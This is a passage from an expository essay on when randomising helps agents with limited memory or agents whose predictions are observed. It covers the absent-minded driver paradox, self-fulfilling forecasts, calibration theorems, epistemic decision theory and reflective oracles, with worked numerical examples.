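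Icard also describes a 1993 experiment by Machado, who gave pigeons two keys to peck and fed them more often the more evenly their pecks covered every possible sequence of a given length. For single pecks, the best strategy was to alternate left and right, and the pigeons learned it. For pairs, it was to repeat left, left, right, right, which they learned with a little more trouble. For triples, it was to repeat a pattern of eight pecks, which none of them learned. Nearly all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance. This fits the idea that animals randomise when the deterministic solution takes too much memory, although Icard grants that the longer pattern is also harder to find.

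In one of his examples, randomness helps for a different reason. It protects against the worst possible sequence of inputs, as it did for the program that consulted experts. A restaurant owner wants to know how many different people ate there in a year, but can't keep a list. She can pick at random a formula that turns any name into a number between 0 and 1, and remember only the smallest number so far. If it is 0.001, she has probably had about a thousand different customers. This method works for any sequence of customers, which no deterministic method with so little memory can do. But she picks the formula only once, so she is choosing at random among deterministic methods that each use equally little memory while running. If she had definite probabilities for who would come, some fixed formula would do at least as well.

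### The absent-minded driver

Imperfect recall means that a decision-maker loses information he once had, including information about what he has already done. It is a nuisance for the driver in the stop-sign example, but Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, found a case in which it seems to make a person disagree with his own plan.

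A driver is going home at night along a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. With a single switch to record this, he would get home every time.

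Without it, he must have the same plan for both junctions. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But suppose he tosses a coin afresh at each junction, and continues with probability p. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best value is p = 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3. By tossing a coin, he can sometimes do different things at the two junctions, which no fixed plan allows.

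The driver's coin has to be able to land differently at the two junctions. A pseudo-random generator that restarts from the same seed each time would produce the same result at both. He could instead look at his watch and exit if the second hand is in the last third of the dial, as long as the drive between the junctions takes an unpredictable amount of time. If it always took exactly a minute, the hand would be in the same place at both.

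The driver randomises his action. He is in the same state of mind, with the same beliefs, at both junctions, and the coin determines only what he does next. The agent with three memory states instead uses its coin to determine what it believes, and its belief then determines its guess.

### Thinking again at the junction

Before he sets out, the driver is sure that 2/3 is the best probability, but he may come to doubt this when he reconsiders at a junction.

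He first needs a probability that this is the first junction. On every trip he reaches the first junction, and on 2/3 of trips he also reaches the second. If each junction he reaches counts once, the probability is

1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5.

Now suppose he reconsiders his plan, and takes himself to be choosing a new probability q that will apply here and at any junction still to come. If this is the first junction, q is worth 4q − 3q², as before. If it is the second, q is worth 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q. The new plan therefore seems to be worth

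3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q).

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He now wants to change his plan, even though he knew he would reach a junction and so has learned nothing unexpected. If he changes it, he will do so at every junction he reaches, and a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 gets only 1 on average.

He may notice that his new plan also changes the odds of being at the first junction. If he continues a third of the time, that probability is 3/4, and the same calculation now gives q = 1/2. If he keeps recalculating, his answers swing back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts and settle at 4/9. He then no longer wants to change his plan, but it is worth only about 1.19, less than the plan he started with.

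Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a cruder version of the conflict, in which the driver never uses a coin. His best fixed plan is to continue. If he follows it, he passes both junctions on every trip, so when he reaches one, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to be worth half of 4, or 2, which is more than the 1 he will get by continuing. But if he decides to exit, he must conclude that he would also have exited at any earlier junction, so this one must be the first, and he should continue.

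### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox. The driver has to consider different things at the junction and at home, but if he does so correctly he has no reason to change his plan. Their correction, as Piccione and Rubinstein explain in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), is that the driver controls only what he does now, so he should treat his decision at the other junction as fixed.

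Suppose, then, that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction whatever he does here. If he is at the first junction and continues, he will next get 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he is at the second and continues, he gets 1. So continuing is worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6,

and exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. He has no reason to prefer either, so he may as well toss his coin as planned. No other probability passes this test. A driver who expected to continue more often than 2/3 would find exiting better, and one who expected to continue less often would find continuing better.

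At the junction, tossing the coin therefore does not improve this one action, as the argument against randomising implies. The coin matters because he uses the same method at both junctions. If he always exited, for example, exiting would no longer be as good as continuing.

This reply depends on the figure of 3/5, but one could instead count each trip once and divide it equally between the junctions it reaches. On a third of trips the driver reaches only the first junction, and on the other two thirds he is equally likely to be at either, so the probability of being at the first is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. With this belief, continuing now is worth 1.67 and exiting 1.33, so the driver would again want to depart from his plan. He can make his choice on the road agree with his plan if he also goes back to comparing whole plans, using the right belief for each one. If every trip counts once, this is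 the same calculation he made at home, and he again finds that he should continue with probability 2/3.

A way of counting therefore has to be paired with a suitable way of choosing. "Lost memories and useless coins" (Schwarz, 2015) separates the question of whether to count junctions or trips from the question of whether to rate an act by what it causes or by what it would be a sign of. The first question also divides philosophers over the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes either once or twice during an experiment and can't tell the awakenings apart. On the second, a driver who rates exiting by what it would be a sign of must consider that if he exits here, he would probably exit at the other junction too. Schwarz works through all four combinations and finds that they give different results for the driver.

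Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* attributes the link between the two decisions entirely to the driver's poor memory. Similar puzzles usually need someone else to predict what the agent will do.

### Losing track without learning anything

If the driver counts junctions, his beliefs can change without new evidence. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, show this with a passenger who makes no decisions. The car exits at each of two junctions with probability 1/2, so before the trip the passenger gives probability 1/2 to the car taking the first exit. When he finds himself at a junction and can't tell which, he gives probability 2/3 to its being the first. His probability that the car takes the first exit therefore falls to 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, even though he was certain beforehand that he would find himself at a junction.

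Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, thinks beliefs shouldn't change in this way. He argues that you shouldn't revise a belief because of information you knew you would receive. In his main example, you spend a week building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat, and switch it on that Friday. You and the duplicate then have the same experiences and apparent memories, so your evidence doesn't seem to settle which of the two you are. Schwarz says you should remain confident that you are the original, as you were on Monday.

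One of his arguments uses a bet, in a version of the story where your whole body and its surroundings are duplicated. On Monday you pay $0.90 for a ticket that is worth $1 if you once went to school. If you later become unsure whether you are the duplicate, who never went to school, you will gladly sell the ticket back for $0.60. This guarantees a loss of $0.30, which you could have predicted when you bought the ticket.

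This principle would seem to keep the passenger's probability for the first exit at 1/2, which is what he gets by counting trips. But the driver can't use it to work out which junction he is at. You can carry your confidence over from Monday to Friday because you still have it on Friday. The driver arrives at both junctions with the same beliefs, so he has no earlier belief about his position to keep.

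### Policies without memory

Engineers meet the driver's problem whenever they build a system that responds only to what it currently observes. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms that look the same. The left button is correct in one room, and the right button is correct in the other. Pressing the correct button gives a reward of 1 and moves the robot to the other room. Pressing the wrong one gives a reward of −1 and leaves the robot where it is. If the robot always presses the same button, it will soon be stuck in the room where that button is wrong, receiving −1 at every step. If it presses a button at random, its average reward is 0. If it remembered which button it pressed last and what reward it received, it would choose correctly nearly every time.

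Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in 1994 that, for agents with no memory, the best random policy can be better than the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large amount. They also showed that the best random policy can be worse than a policy that uses memory, again by an arbitrarily large amount. The driver's expected payoff rises in the same order, from 1 with the best fixed plan to 4/3 with a coin and 4 with a single bit of memory.

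Finding the right probabilities can also be hard. The driver only had to maximise 4p − 3p², but a longer journey with several kinds of junction leads to a polynomial in many variables. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding the best plan in such single-player games is NP-hard, and that even getting close to the best is hard in general. They also studied the weaker condition that Aumann and colleagues proposed, under which the player never has a reason to change the action in front of him. A plan meets this condition when no small change in its probabilities makes the polynomial larger. Such plans are probably easier to find, although nobody knows a fast method for every game. But a complicated game may have many of them, so a player who has found one can't assume it is the best.

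## Predictions that change what they predict

The absent-minded driver gains from flipping a coin even though nobody is watching him. Being watched may give an agent another reason to randomise. Nothing in Alexei's video game can read his mind, but Emmy's map is part of her world, so other people can look at it and act on what they see, and their actions may make the map false.

### Two roads

In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth imagines an official in New York's transport department who checks Google's traffic map and closes roads to make the map as wrong as possible. Drivers can also make it wrong unintentionally, because if enough of them follow it to the emptiest road, that road fills up. Wentworth suggests that the mapmakers could be most accurate by randomising among a few routes, so that traffic reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no driver gains by switching. He gives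 no numbers, but two roads are enough to show the idea.

Suppose a fraction x of drivers takes road A, and the journey then takes 10 + 20x minutes on A and 20 + 10(1 − x) minutes on B.

| Fraction of drivers on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 20 | 25 |
| 2/3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 |

If the map sends everyone to A, B is 10 minutes faster. If it sends everyone to B, A is 20 minutes faster. Either way, the advice is bad. But if the map sends each driver to A with probability 2/3, both roads take about 23.3 minutes and no driver has a reason to ignore the map.

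The map has to make a separate random draw for each driver. If it made one draw each morning and gave everyone the same advice, the advice would be wrong every day.

Chance isn't strictly necessary, though. With 900 drivers, random draws typically send between 586 and 614 to A, which changes the journey on A by up to about 20 seconds. Sending every third driver to B would remove this variation. Chance is useful because it lets the map send drivers different ways without distinguishing between them or storing its last recommendation. The absent-minded driver used his coin in the same way at the two junctions.

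If half the drivers took each road, the average journey would be 22.5 minutes, shorter than when both roads take equal time, but the drivers on B would want to switch. So it matters what the map is for, and Wentworth admitted that he hadn't said how to score it. He hoped that a theory of maps that don't affect what they describe would settle how to do so.

### A public forecast that comes true

A public forecast is the same for everyone, unlike a map, which can give different drivers different advice. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes two replies from 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts. Both used fixed-point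 theorems.

Suppose the map publishes a forecast p of the fraction of drivers who will take road A, and after reading it a fraction g(p) does so. The forecast comes true if g(p) = p. Some drivers have their own reasons to prefer one road, so they respond gradually, according to

g(p) = 1 − 0.75p.

If the map forecasts that road A will be empty, every driver takes it. If it forecasts that every driver will take A, a quarter of them still do. A forecast that 4/7 of drivers, or about 57%, will take A comes true. Road A then takes 21.4 minutes and B takes 24.3, and the drivers who stay on B like it enough to accept a trip about three minutes longer.

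Such a forecast exists for any continuous response. The fraction g(p) lies between 0 and 1, so g(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. Because g is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p between 0 and 1 inclusive. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the traffic on every road in a city.

The forecast is correct without any randomness, even though everyone reads it and reacts to it. But the theorem doesn't show how to find it. If the map published yesterday's traffic each day, starting with an empty road A, the fraction on A on successive days would be 100%, 25%, 81%, 39%, 71% and so on, approaching 57%. If each extra percentage point in the forecast drove away more than one percentage point of traffic, the swings would grow instead, although a correct forecast would still exist.

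There can also be more than one prediction that would come true if people believed it. A bank survives if depositors expect it to, because they leave their money in it, but fails if they expect it to fail, because they withdraw their money. Either forecast would be correct, so we can't choose between them on accuracy alone. Demski similarly argued in reply to Wentworth that one has to choose a map with its effects in mind, to avoid catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies.

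Votes and cars come in whole numbers, so the response can't really be continuous. This matters little if the true count is a continuous response rounded to the nearest whole number, because a forecast that would be exactly right without rounding is then off by at most half a vote or half a car. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a more serious limit in markets under uncertainty. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

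### When the response jumps

The argument fails if the response jumps. Suppose a rain-maker reads the forecast and makes it rain exactly when the forecast chance of rain is below 50%. Then g(p) drops from 1 to 0 at p = 50% without ever equalling p, and every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

Jumps can occur even when nobody is acting maliciously. Perdomo mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students whose predicted probability of some outcome is below a fixed threshold. Near that threshold, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help.

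The traffic forecast also has a jump if all drivers take whichever road has the lower forecast time. They all choose A if the forecast share of drivers on A is below 2/3, and all choose B if it is above. At exactly 2/3 they are indifferent, and the forecast comes true if two-thirds of them take A. They could split this way by tossing coins. Reflective oracles, described in the next section, use probabilities to close a similar gap. The gap remains in the rain-maker example because he is never indifferent.

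The forecaster could try to close the gap by choosing at random between 49% and 51%. It would then rain half the time, which would match the average forecast of 50%. But anyone who heard the forecast would know not to believe it, because it always rains after a forecast of 49% and never after one of 51%.

Perdomo gives a milder example, in which the true chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it if the forecast is higher. No single forecast can then be right. Choosing between 50% and a very slightly higher number with equal probability makes the forecasts right on average, but each one is still off by one point.

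### Keeping a good record

A forecaster who makes a prediction every day can aim for a good long-run record. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, take their definition from the statistician Philip Dawid. Look at all the days on which the forecaster gave, say, a 70% chance of rain, and see how often it rained. If it rained on about 70% of them, and the same holds for every other probability used, the forecaster is calibrated. The calibration error after T days is

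K = Σ (n(p)/T) × |r(p) − p|,

where n(p) is the number of days with forecast p, and r(p) is the fraction of those days on which it rained.

Calibration is an undemanding test. If rainy and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is one who gives 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one. A forecaster who gives 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one is not calibrated, although these forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

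Yet no deterministic forecaster can be sure of passing. Oakes and Dawid showed this in 1985, and the rain-maker example is enough to prove it. He makes it rain on every day with a forecast below 50% and on no other day, so each forecast is at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on days with that forecast, and K never falls below 0.5. If he knows the forecaster's rule and the past weather, he can work out the forecast himself without waiting for the announcement.

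A second forecaster who knew the first one's rule could predict this weather perfectly, so it isn't inherently unpredictable. But someone could then make weather that the second forecaster would also get wrong.

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) proved that a forecaster who can randomise can be calibrated whatever the weather does. Their later paper gives a short proof based on a game between the forecaster and nature. Suppose nature had to reveal its method first, including the odds of any random choices but not their results. The forecaster could then calculate each day's chance of rain, announce it to the nearest percentage point, and be very nearly calibrated in the long run. By the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, going first is no disadvantage to a player who can randomise. The forecaster must therefore have a random strategy that does just as well, on average,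 against every method nature could use.

### How the random forecaster does it

The proof doesn't describe the strategy, but *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives one simple enough to run by hand. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10% and counts how many more rainy days than expected followed each forecast. Part of the record might look like this.

| Forecast | Days used | Rainy days expected | Rainy days observed | Excess |
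|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 17 | −3 |

There was more rain than predicted after forecasts of 40% and less after forecasts of 50%. The forecaster now chooses randomly between the two, picking 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. These odds make the expected excess zero, because 1/3 × 6 − 2/3 × 3 = 0.

If it rains, the record gets worse if he said 40% and better if he said 50%. If it stays dry, the reverse happens. To see the overall effect, square each excess and add up the squares. When the forecaster announces c, the total changes by roughly twice the excess at c times (a − c), where a is 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The expected change is therefore

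- 2 × (1/3 × 6 × 0.6 − 2/3 × 3 × 0.5) = 0.4 if it rains, and
- 2 × (−1/3 × 6 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 3 × 0.5) = 0.4 if it doesn't.

The rain-maker's choice doesn't affect this figure. There is also an extra term, but it never exceeds 1 and becomes negligible over a long record. If the forecaster had simply said 40% and it had rained, the total would have grown by 7.2 instead of 0.4. The 0.4 comes from the gap between the two forecasts, so a finer scale would reduce it.

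The forecaster can always find a suitable pair. The excess at 0% can't be negative and the excess at 100% can't be positive, so it either equals zero at some forecast or changes sign between two neighbours. If it equals zero, he announces that forecast without tossing a coin. Foster and Hart prove that a slight variant, which uses average errors instead of totals, keeps the long-run calibration error to at most half the gap between neighbouring forecasts, or 5 points here.

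They also remark that "forecasting" is a misnomer for this. The forecaster knows nothing about the weather and only balances his past errors, so good calibration does not prove that someone can predict anything.

### Who sees the draw

The rain-maker may know the forecaster's method, his whole record and today's odds of 1/3 and 2/3, but he has to choose the weather before he learns which forecast the forecaster has drawn. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe the usual opponent as one who sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation.

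If the rain-maker sees the draw first, he can make it rain after 40% and keep it dry after 50%. Both excesses then grow, and the expected change is 4.4 instead of 0.4. He can also go back to making it rain whenever the announced forecast is below 50%. The calibration error is then at least 0.5, as it was for the deterministic forecaster.

The 1998 theorem protects a forecaster against people who know his method, but only if they commit to their actions before he announces his forecast. This is a severe restriction for public forecasts, because drivers, voters and investors usually read a forecast before they act on it, and by then the random choice has been made.

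*Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) shows that a forecaster can pass a relaxed calibration test even when everyone sees the forecast first. The relaxed test pools days with nearly equal forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gave 30.01% on 200 days, of which 10 were rainy, and 29.99% on 100 days, of which 80 were rainy. He does terribly on the original test. But it rained on 90 of the 300 days, exactly 30%, so he is "smoothly" calibrated.

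A forecaster can pass this test against the rain-maker by saying 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains on every even day and no odd day, so it rains half the time, and every forecast is close to 50%. Foster and Hart prove that some deterministic method is smoothly calibrated against every opponent, including one who reads the forecast before acting. The method needs to use only a limited number of recent days.

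If people respond continuously, smoothly calibrated forecasting also finds the forecasts that Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved to exist. Whenever the traffic map publishes a forecast near p, the fraction of drivers on road A is near g(p), so the map can be smoothly calibrated only if most of its forecasts are near 57%. The mapmakers don't need to know how drivers respond. In their 2021 paper, Foster and Hart trace the difference between the two kinds of calibration to their mathematics. Random forecasters rely on the minimax theorem, while deterministic ones rely on fixed points, which are harder to compute. For yes/no events the two coincide, because both need only the argument about a quantity that changes sign.

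Forecasts that pass the relaxed test can still lead to losses for anyone who acts on an exact threshold. Suppose a walker gains 1 from carrying an umbrella on a rainy day and loses 1 from carrying it on a dry day, so she carries it when the forecast is at least 50%. If the forecast is 50.01% on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day, she carries it only on dry days. With equal numbers of dry and rainy days, she loses an average of 0.5 a day compared with always leaving the umbrella at home. If she tossed a coin whenever the forecast was very close to 50%, she would break even on average. Foster and Hart suggest that users should switch gradually between actions near a threshold, for instance by randomising. The forecaster then doesn't need to randomise, but the user may have to.

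### Accurate forecasts and good ones

Performative prediction is the study of forecasts that influence their own outcomes. Perdomo, who works in this field, shows how to learn an accurate forecasting rule without assuming that people's responses vary continuously with the forecast. The forecaster runs a deterministic method for n rounds, observing the outcome after each forecast, then stops learning and keeps all n rules used. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of these rules at random and announces its forecast.

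The resulting forecasts pass a set of tests chosen in advance. Each test assigns a weight c(x,p) to a case with features x and forecast p, and the forecaster passes if the average of c(x,p)(y − p) is close to zero, where y is the outcome. With suitable methods, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A test with a constant weight only checks whether forecasts are right on average, which was the standard used in 1954. Other tests can check whether forecasts are right for a particular group of people.

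The forecaster can cope with jumps partly because the tests barely register small differences between forecasts. In the methods Perdomo describes in detail, the tests use weights that vary continuously with the forecast, so the weights are almost the same at 50% and at a very slightly higher number. In his example with the one-point gap, the closer the two forecasts are to each other, the more nearly they pass every such test, even though each is still wrong by one point.

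A small error of this kind may not matter, but Perdomo finds a bigger problem in the same example. A forecast near 50% makes the event happen about half the time, which gives an average squared error of 0.25, the worst available. A forecast of 0% would make the chance of the event 1%, for an error of only 0.01, and a forecast of 100% would do equally well. The forecaster near 50% can't see this in his own data, which include only the outcomes that his forecasts produced. On those outcomes, no other forecast would have scored noticeably better.

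A forecaster judged on accuracy has a reason to steer people towards whatever outcome is easiest to predict. Whether this is good depends on the event. A forecaster who could make a disease either certain or nearly impossible would be equally accurate in both cases.

### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Private beliefs can also influence events if they show. Demski referred Wentworth to "Epistemic Decision Theory" (2013), a paper by the philosopher Hilary Greaves in which she asks whether it is rational to choose beliefs for their accuracy, much as one chooses actions for their results.

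In one of her cases, Alice hopes for a promotion from an insecure boss who dislikes confident people. She can't hide her confidence. If she believes to degree x that she will get the promotion, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Only a belief of 1/2 matches the chance it produces. It also has the lowest expected squared error,

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x² = 1 − 3x + 3x²,

which is 0.25 at x = 1/2. Here the fixed point is also the best belief.

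Bob, by contrast, is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If he believes to degree x that he will succeed, his chance of success is x. Any degree of belief therefore matches his chance of success, but some are more accurate than others. The expected squared error is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 if he is half confident and zero if he is certain of either success or failure. The two certainties are equally accurate, though he presumably prefers to succeed.

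In a third, more troubling case, a woman sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If she believes to degree q that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − q/2. If she believes what she sees, q = 1 and each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2. The best she can do is assign that probability to each, which gives a total squared error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she instead becomes certain that there is no child in front of her, q = 0 and all ten are sure to come out. She can then predict the ten perfectly and is wrong only about the first child, for a total error of 1.

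Almost nobody thinks the agent should deny what she can plainly see. Greaves compared several rules for choosing beliefs and found that one based on what a belief causes gives sensible answers in most of her examples, but no rule seemed to handle cases like this. She took this as evidence that rational belief isn't simply a matter of choosing whatever has the most accurate results.

### A case for incoherence

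Michael Caie used a self-referential belief to argue for the more radical conclusion that it can be rational to have incoherent beliefs. Normally your degrees of belief in a claim and its negation should add up to 1, which is part of what philosophers mean by coherence. Caie's argument concerns claims like "your degree of belief in this claim is below 50%". This works like the rain-maker's rule, with the belief in place of the forecast. The claim is true if you give it less than 50% and false otherwise.

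| Belief in the claim | Belief in its negation | Is the claim true? | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | yes | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | no | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no | 0.25 |

The best coherent pair of beliefs gives 0.5 to both the claim and its negation. But the claim is false when you give it 0.5, so you can be more accurate by keeping it at 0.5 and raising its negation to 1. These beliefs add up to 1.5, but their error is half as large.

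One reply is that this comparison judges a belief partly by how it changes the facts. Once you hold the beliefs 0.5 and 1, the claim is false, and the coherent pair 0 and 1 would fit that fact perfectly. The usual accuracy arguments for coherence hold the facts fixed in this way when they compare beliefs. You can't adopt 0 and 1 without making the claim true, but that is an effect of the beliefs, not a measure of how well they fit the facts. Caie's comparison counts such effects, and so does the reasoning by which the woman in the garden should ignore the child in front of her. If you reject that reasoning, you have a reason to reject Caie's as well.

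The reply defends coherence well, but it leaves you with no belief you can keep. If you hold the facts fixed, you should abandon any belief you adopt. At 0.5 you should move to 0, at 0 you should move to 1, and at 1 you should move back to 0.

Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that philosophers have confused two projects that are both called epistemic decision theory. They reject a widely held principle, Propriety, at least as a part of that theory. Propriety requires, roughly, that accuracy be measured so that anyone with coherent beliefs expects their own beliefs to be more accurate than any alternative. Bob's case makes this doubtful once we count the effects of holding a belief, because if he is half confident, he can calculate that he would be more accurate if he were certain.

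### Does a coin help here?

Randomising doesn't make Alice more accurate. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to be 40% or 60% confident, her expected error would be 0.28, because it is 0.28 at either confidence. If she were simply 50% confident, it would be 0.25. The ordinary argument against randomising still applies, because her boss reacts to the belief she actually has, not to the odds with which she chose it. It also applies to Caie's claim, because whether that claim is true depends on the belief you end up with.

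Keeping the draw secret doesn't improve the guaranteed accuracy of a yes/no forecast either. A forecaster who says 50% every day has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the rain-maker does. If he randomises around some average m, the rain-maker can choose the outcome further from m, which makes the expected squared error at least 0.25. The secret draw does keep him calibrated in the long run, whereas always saying 50% would leave him badly calibrated if, for example, it rained every day.

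An embedded agent may find it hard to keep a random draw secret. Its coin, memory and beliefs are all physical, so an opponent could inspect them, or might get the same draw by running a copy of the agent. To benefit from randomising, the agent has to toss its coin after the opponent has committed to an action, or where the opponent can't yet see the result.

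## What the formal frameworks for embedded agents achieve

An opponent who can run a copy of an agent's program may be able to predict everything the agent does. If two agents can do this to each other, it isn't obvious that either can reason consistently. Several formal theories are attempts to describe agents that can reason consistently even then. The one that relies most on chance uses a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, whose answers may be random only where a definite answer could lead to a contradiction.

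### Two programs that predict each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from a game called Matching Pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each knows the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads and the second can predict this, the second will play tails. But the first can predict that too, and so will play tails instead. For any pair of choices, one of the programs has either predicted wrongly or chosen badly.

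A program can't solve this by running its opponent's code, because the opponent will also run the first program's code and neither will ever finish. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops, doesn't help either. A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines with halting oracles.

Game theory avoids the problem by letting players choose at random. But it starts with a list of players and treats them as special, although real players are physical objects like any other. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted a theory in which an agent's opponents are an ordinary part of its environment.

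### What the oracle answers

Suppose a machine M prints either 0 or 1. It may toss coins, and it may consult the oracle. The oracle takes questions of the form "Does M print 1 with probability above p?" and follows three rules:

- If M prints 1 with probability above p, the answer is always yes.
- If M prints 1 with probability below p, the answer is always no.
- If M prints 1 with probability exactly p, the answer may be random, with any odds.

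An oracle is reflective if it follows these rules for every machine, including machines that consult the same oracle. It draws each answer separately, even if a machine repeats a query.

A machine can query the oracle on whether the machine itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2, then print 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. This is possible because a program can refer to its own source code by a standard technique. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine prints 1 with probability 1 − q.

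| Chance of "yes" (q) | Chance that the machine prints 1 | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | always yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | always yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | any odds |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | always no |
| 1 | 0 | always no |

Any q below 0.5 would have to be 1, and any q above 0.5 would have to be 0, so only q = 0.5 is consistent.

Other machines can require uneven odds. If the machine queries the oracle with a threshold of 0.7 instead of 1/2, it has to print 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time. If it queries the oracle twice with a threshold of 1/2 and prints 1 only after two noes, the probability q of a yes must satisfy (1 − q)² = 1/2, so q is about 0.29.

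This machine behaves like the rain-maker who made every forecast wrong, and it receives the oracle's answer before it acts. But the oracle's answers are still correct. The machine's behaviour depends on a random answer, so it is random too, and the machine prints 1 half the time, whereas the rain-maker's response to each forecast was certain.

A machine can estimate any machine's probability of printing 1 to any desired precision by querying the oracle with different values of p. But no finite number of queries is guaranteed to reveal the exact value, so a machine can't always determine when the oracle is allowed to randomise.

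### Why a consistent oracle exists

The oracle has to be consistent for infinitely many machines that may all query it about one another, so we can't check it by hand as we could for a single machine. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that such an oracle exists.

A reflective oracle can be described by two infinite lists. One gives the chance that the oracle answers yes to each question of the form "Does this machine print 1 with probability above p?", and the other gives the chance that each machine prints 1. We can correct any two such lists by comparing them with each other. If a machine's next step is to toss a fair coin, its corrected chance is the average of the chances for the two states it may move into. If its next step is to consult the oracle, the average is weighted by the chance of a yes. The corrected chance of a yes is 1 if the machine's chance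 of printing 1 is above p and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed. The lists describe a reflective oracle when a correction can leave both unchanged.

The corrected answer jumps from 0 to 1 at p, so Brouwer's theorem, which guarantees correct traffic forecasts, isn't enough here. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem allows each point to lead to a set of permitted values. The set must never be empty or have gaps, and a limit of permitted corrections must itself be permitted. At the jump, every value from 0 to 1 is permitted, which fills the gap. The machine that does the opposite has its fixed point in the middle of that range. Since the lists are infinite, the proof needs an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem, which Ky Fan published in 1952.

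The theorem allows more than one reflective oracle. Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle is consistent if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers yes half the time. Similarly, the bank's fate depends on what its depositors expect.

### From oracles to Nash equilibria

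An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two acts, 0 and 1, without simulating the world. Let u(0) and u(1) be the expected utilities that the acts would bring about, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent considers a machine E that prints 1 with probability

½ × (u(1) − u(0) + 1),

and asks whether this is above 1/2. It takes act 1 if the oracle says yes and act 0 otherwise. For instance, suppose act 0 earns $20 and act 1 earns $15. If we count $20 as a utility of 1, then E prints 1 with probability ½ × (0.75 − 1 + 1) = 0.375. The oracle says no, and the agent takes the $20. It asks only one question, so it can't get into an infinite loop.

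In Matching Pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and count heads as act 1. For the first player, E prints 1 with probability s₂. For the second, it prints 1 with probability 1 − s₁. If s₂ were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were below 1/2, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and s₂ would be 1. The only consistent solution is s₁ = s₂ = 1/2, which is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. The players' programs need no randomness of their own, because the oracle's random answers randomise their choices.

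Fallenstein and colleagues show that this holds in general. When agents of this kind play each other, their choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on the questions they ask. Every equilibrium of the game also has some oracle that produces it. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and will crash unless both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each driver choose at random, so they crash half the time. All three oracles are consistent, so consistency alone doesn't ensure a good outcome.

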